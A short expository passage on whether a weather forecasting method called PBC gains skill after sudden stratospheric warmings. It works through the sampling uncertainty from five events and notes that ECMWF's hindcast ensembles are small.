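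Suppose PBC's gain in the weeks after a sudden warming varies from one event to another by about 0.04. With five events, the average would be uncertain by

0.04 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.018

PBC's average gain for temperature is about 0.026. Even if the gain doubled after sudden warmings, the difference would be only about one and a half times this uncertainty, too little to rule out luck. ECMWF's 20 years of hindcasts could add cases, but each hindcast has only 11 runs, so its probabilities are noisier. This winter, with its record El Niño and weak vortex, will add one more case.
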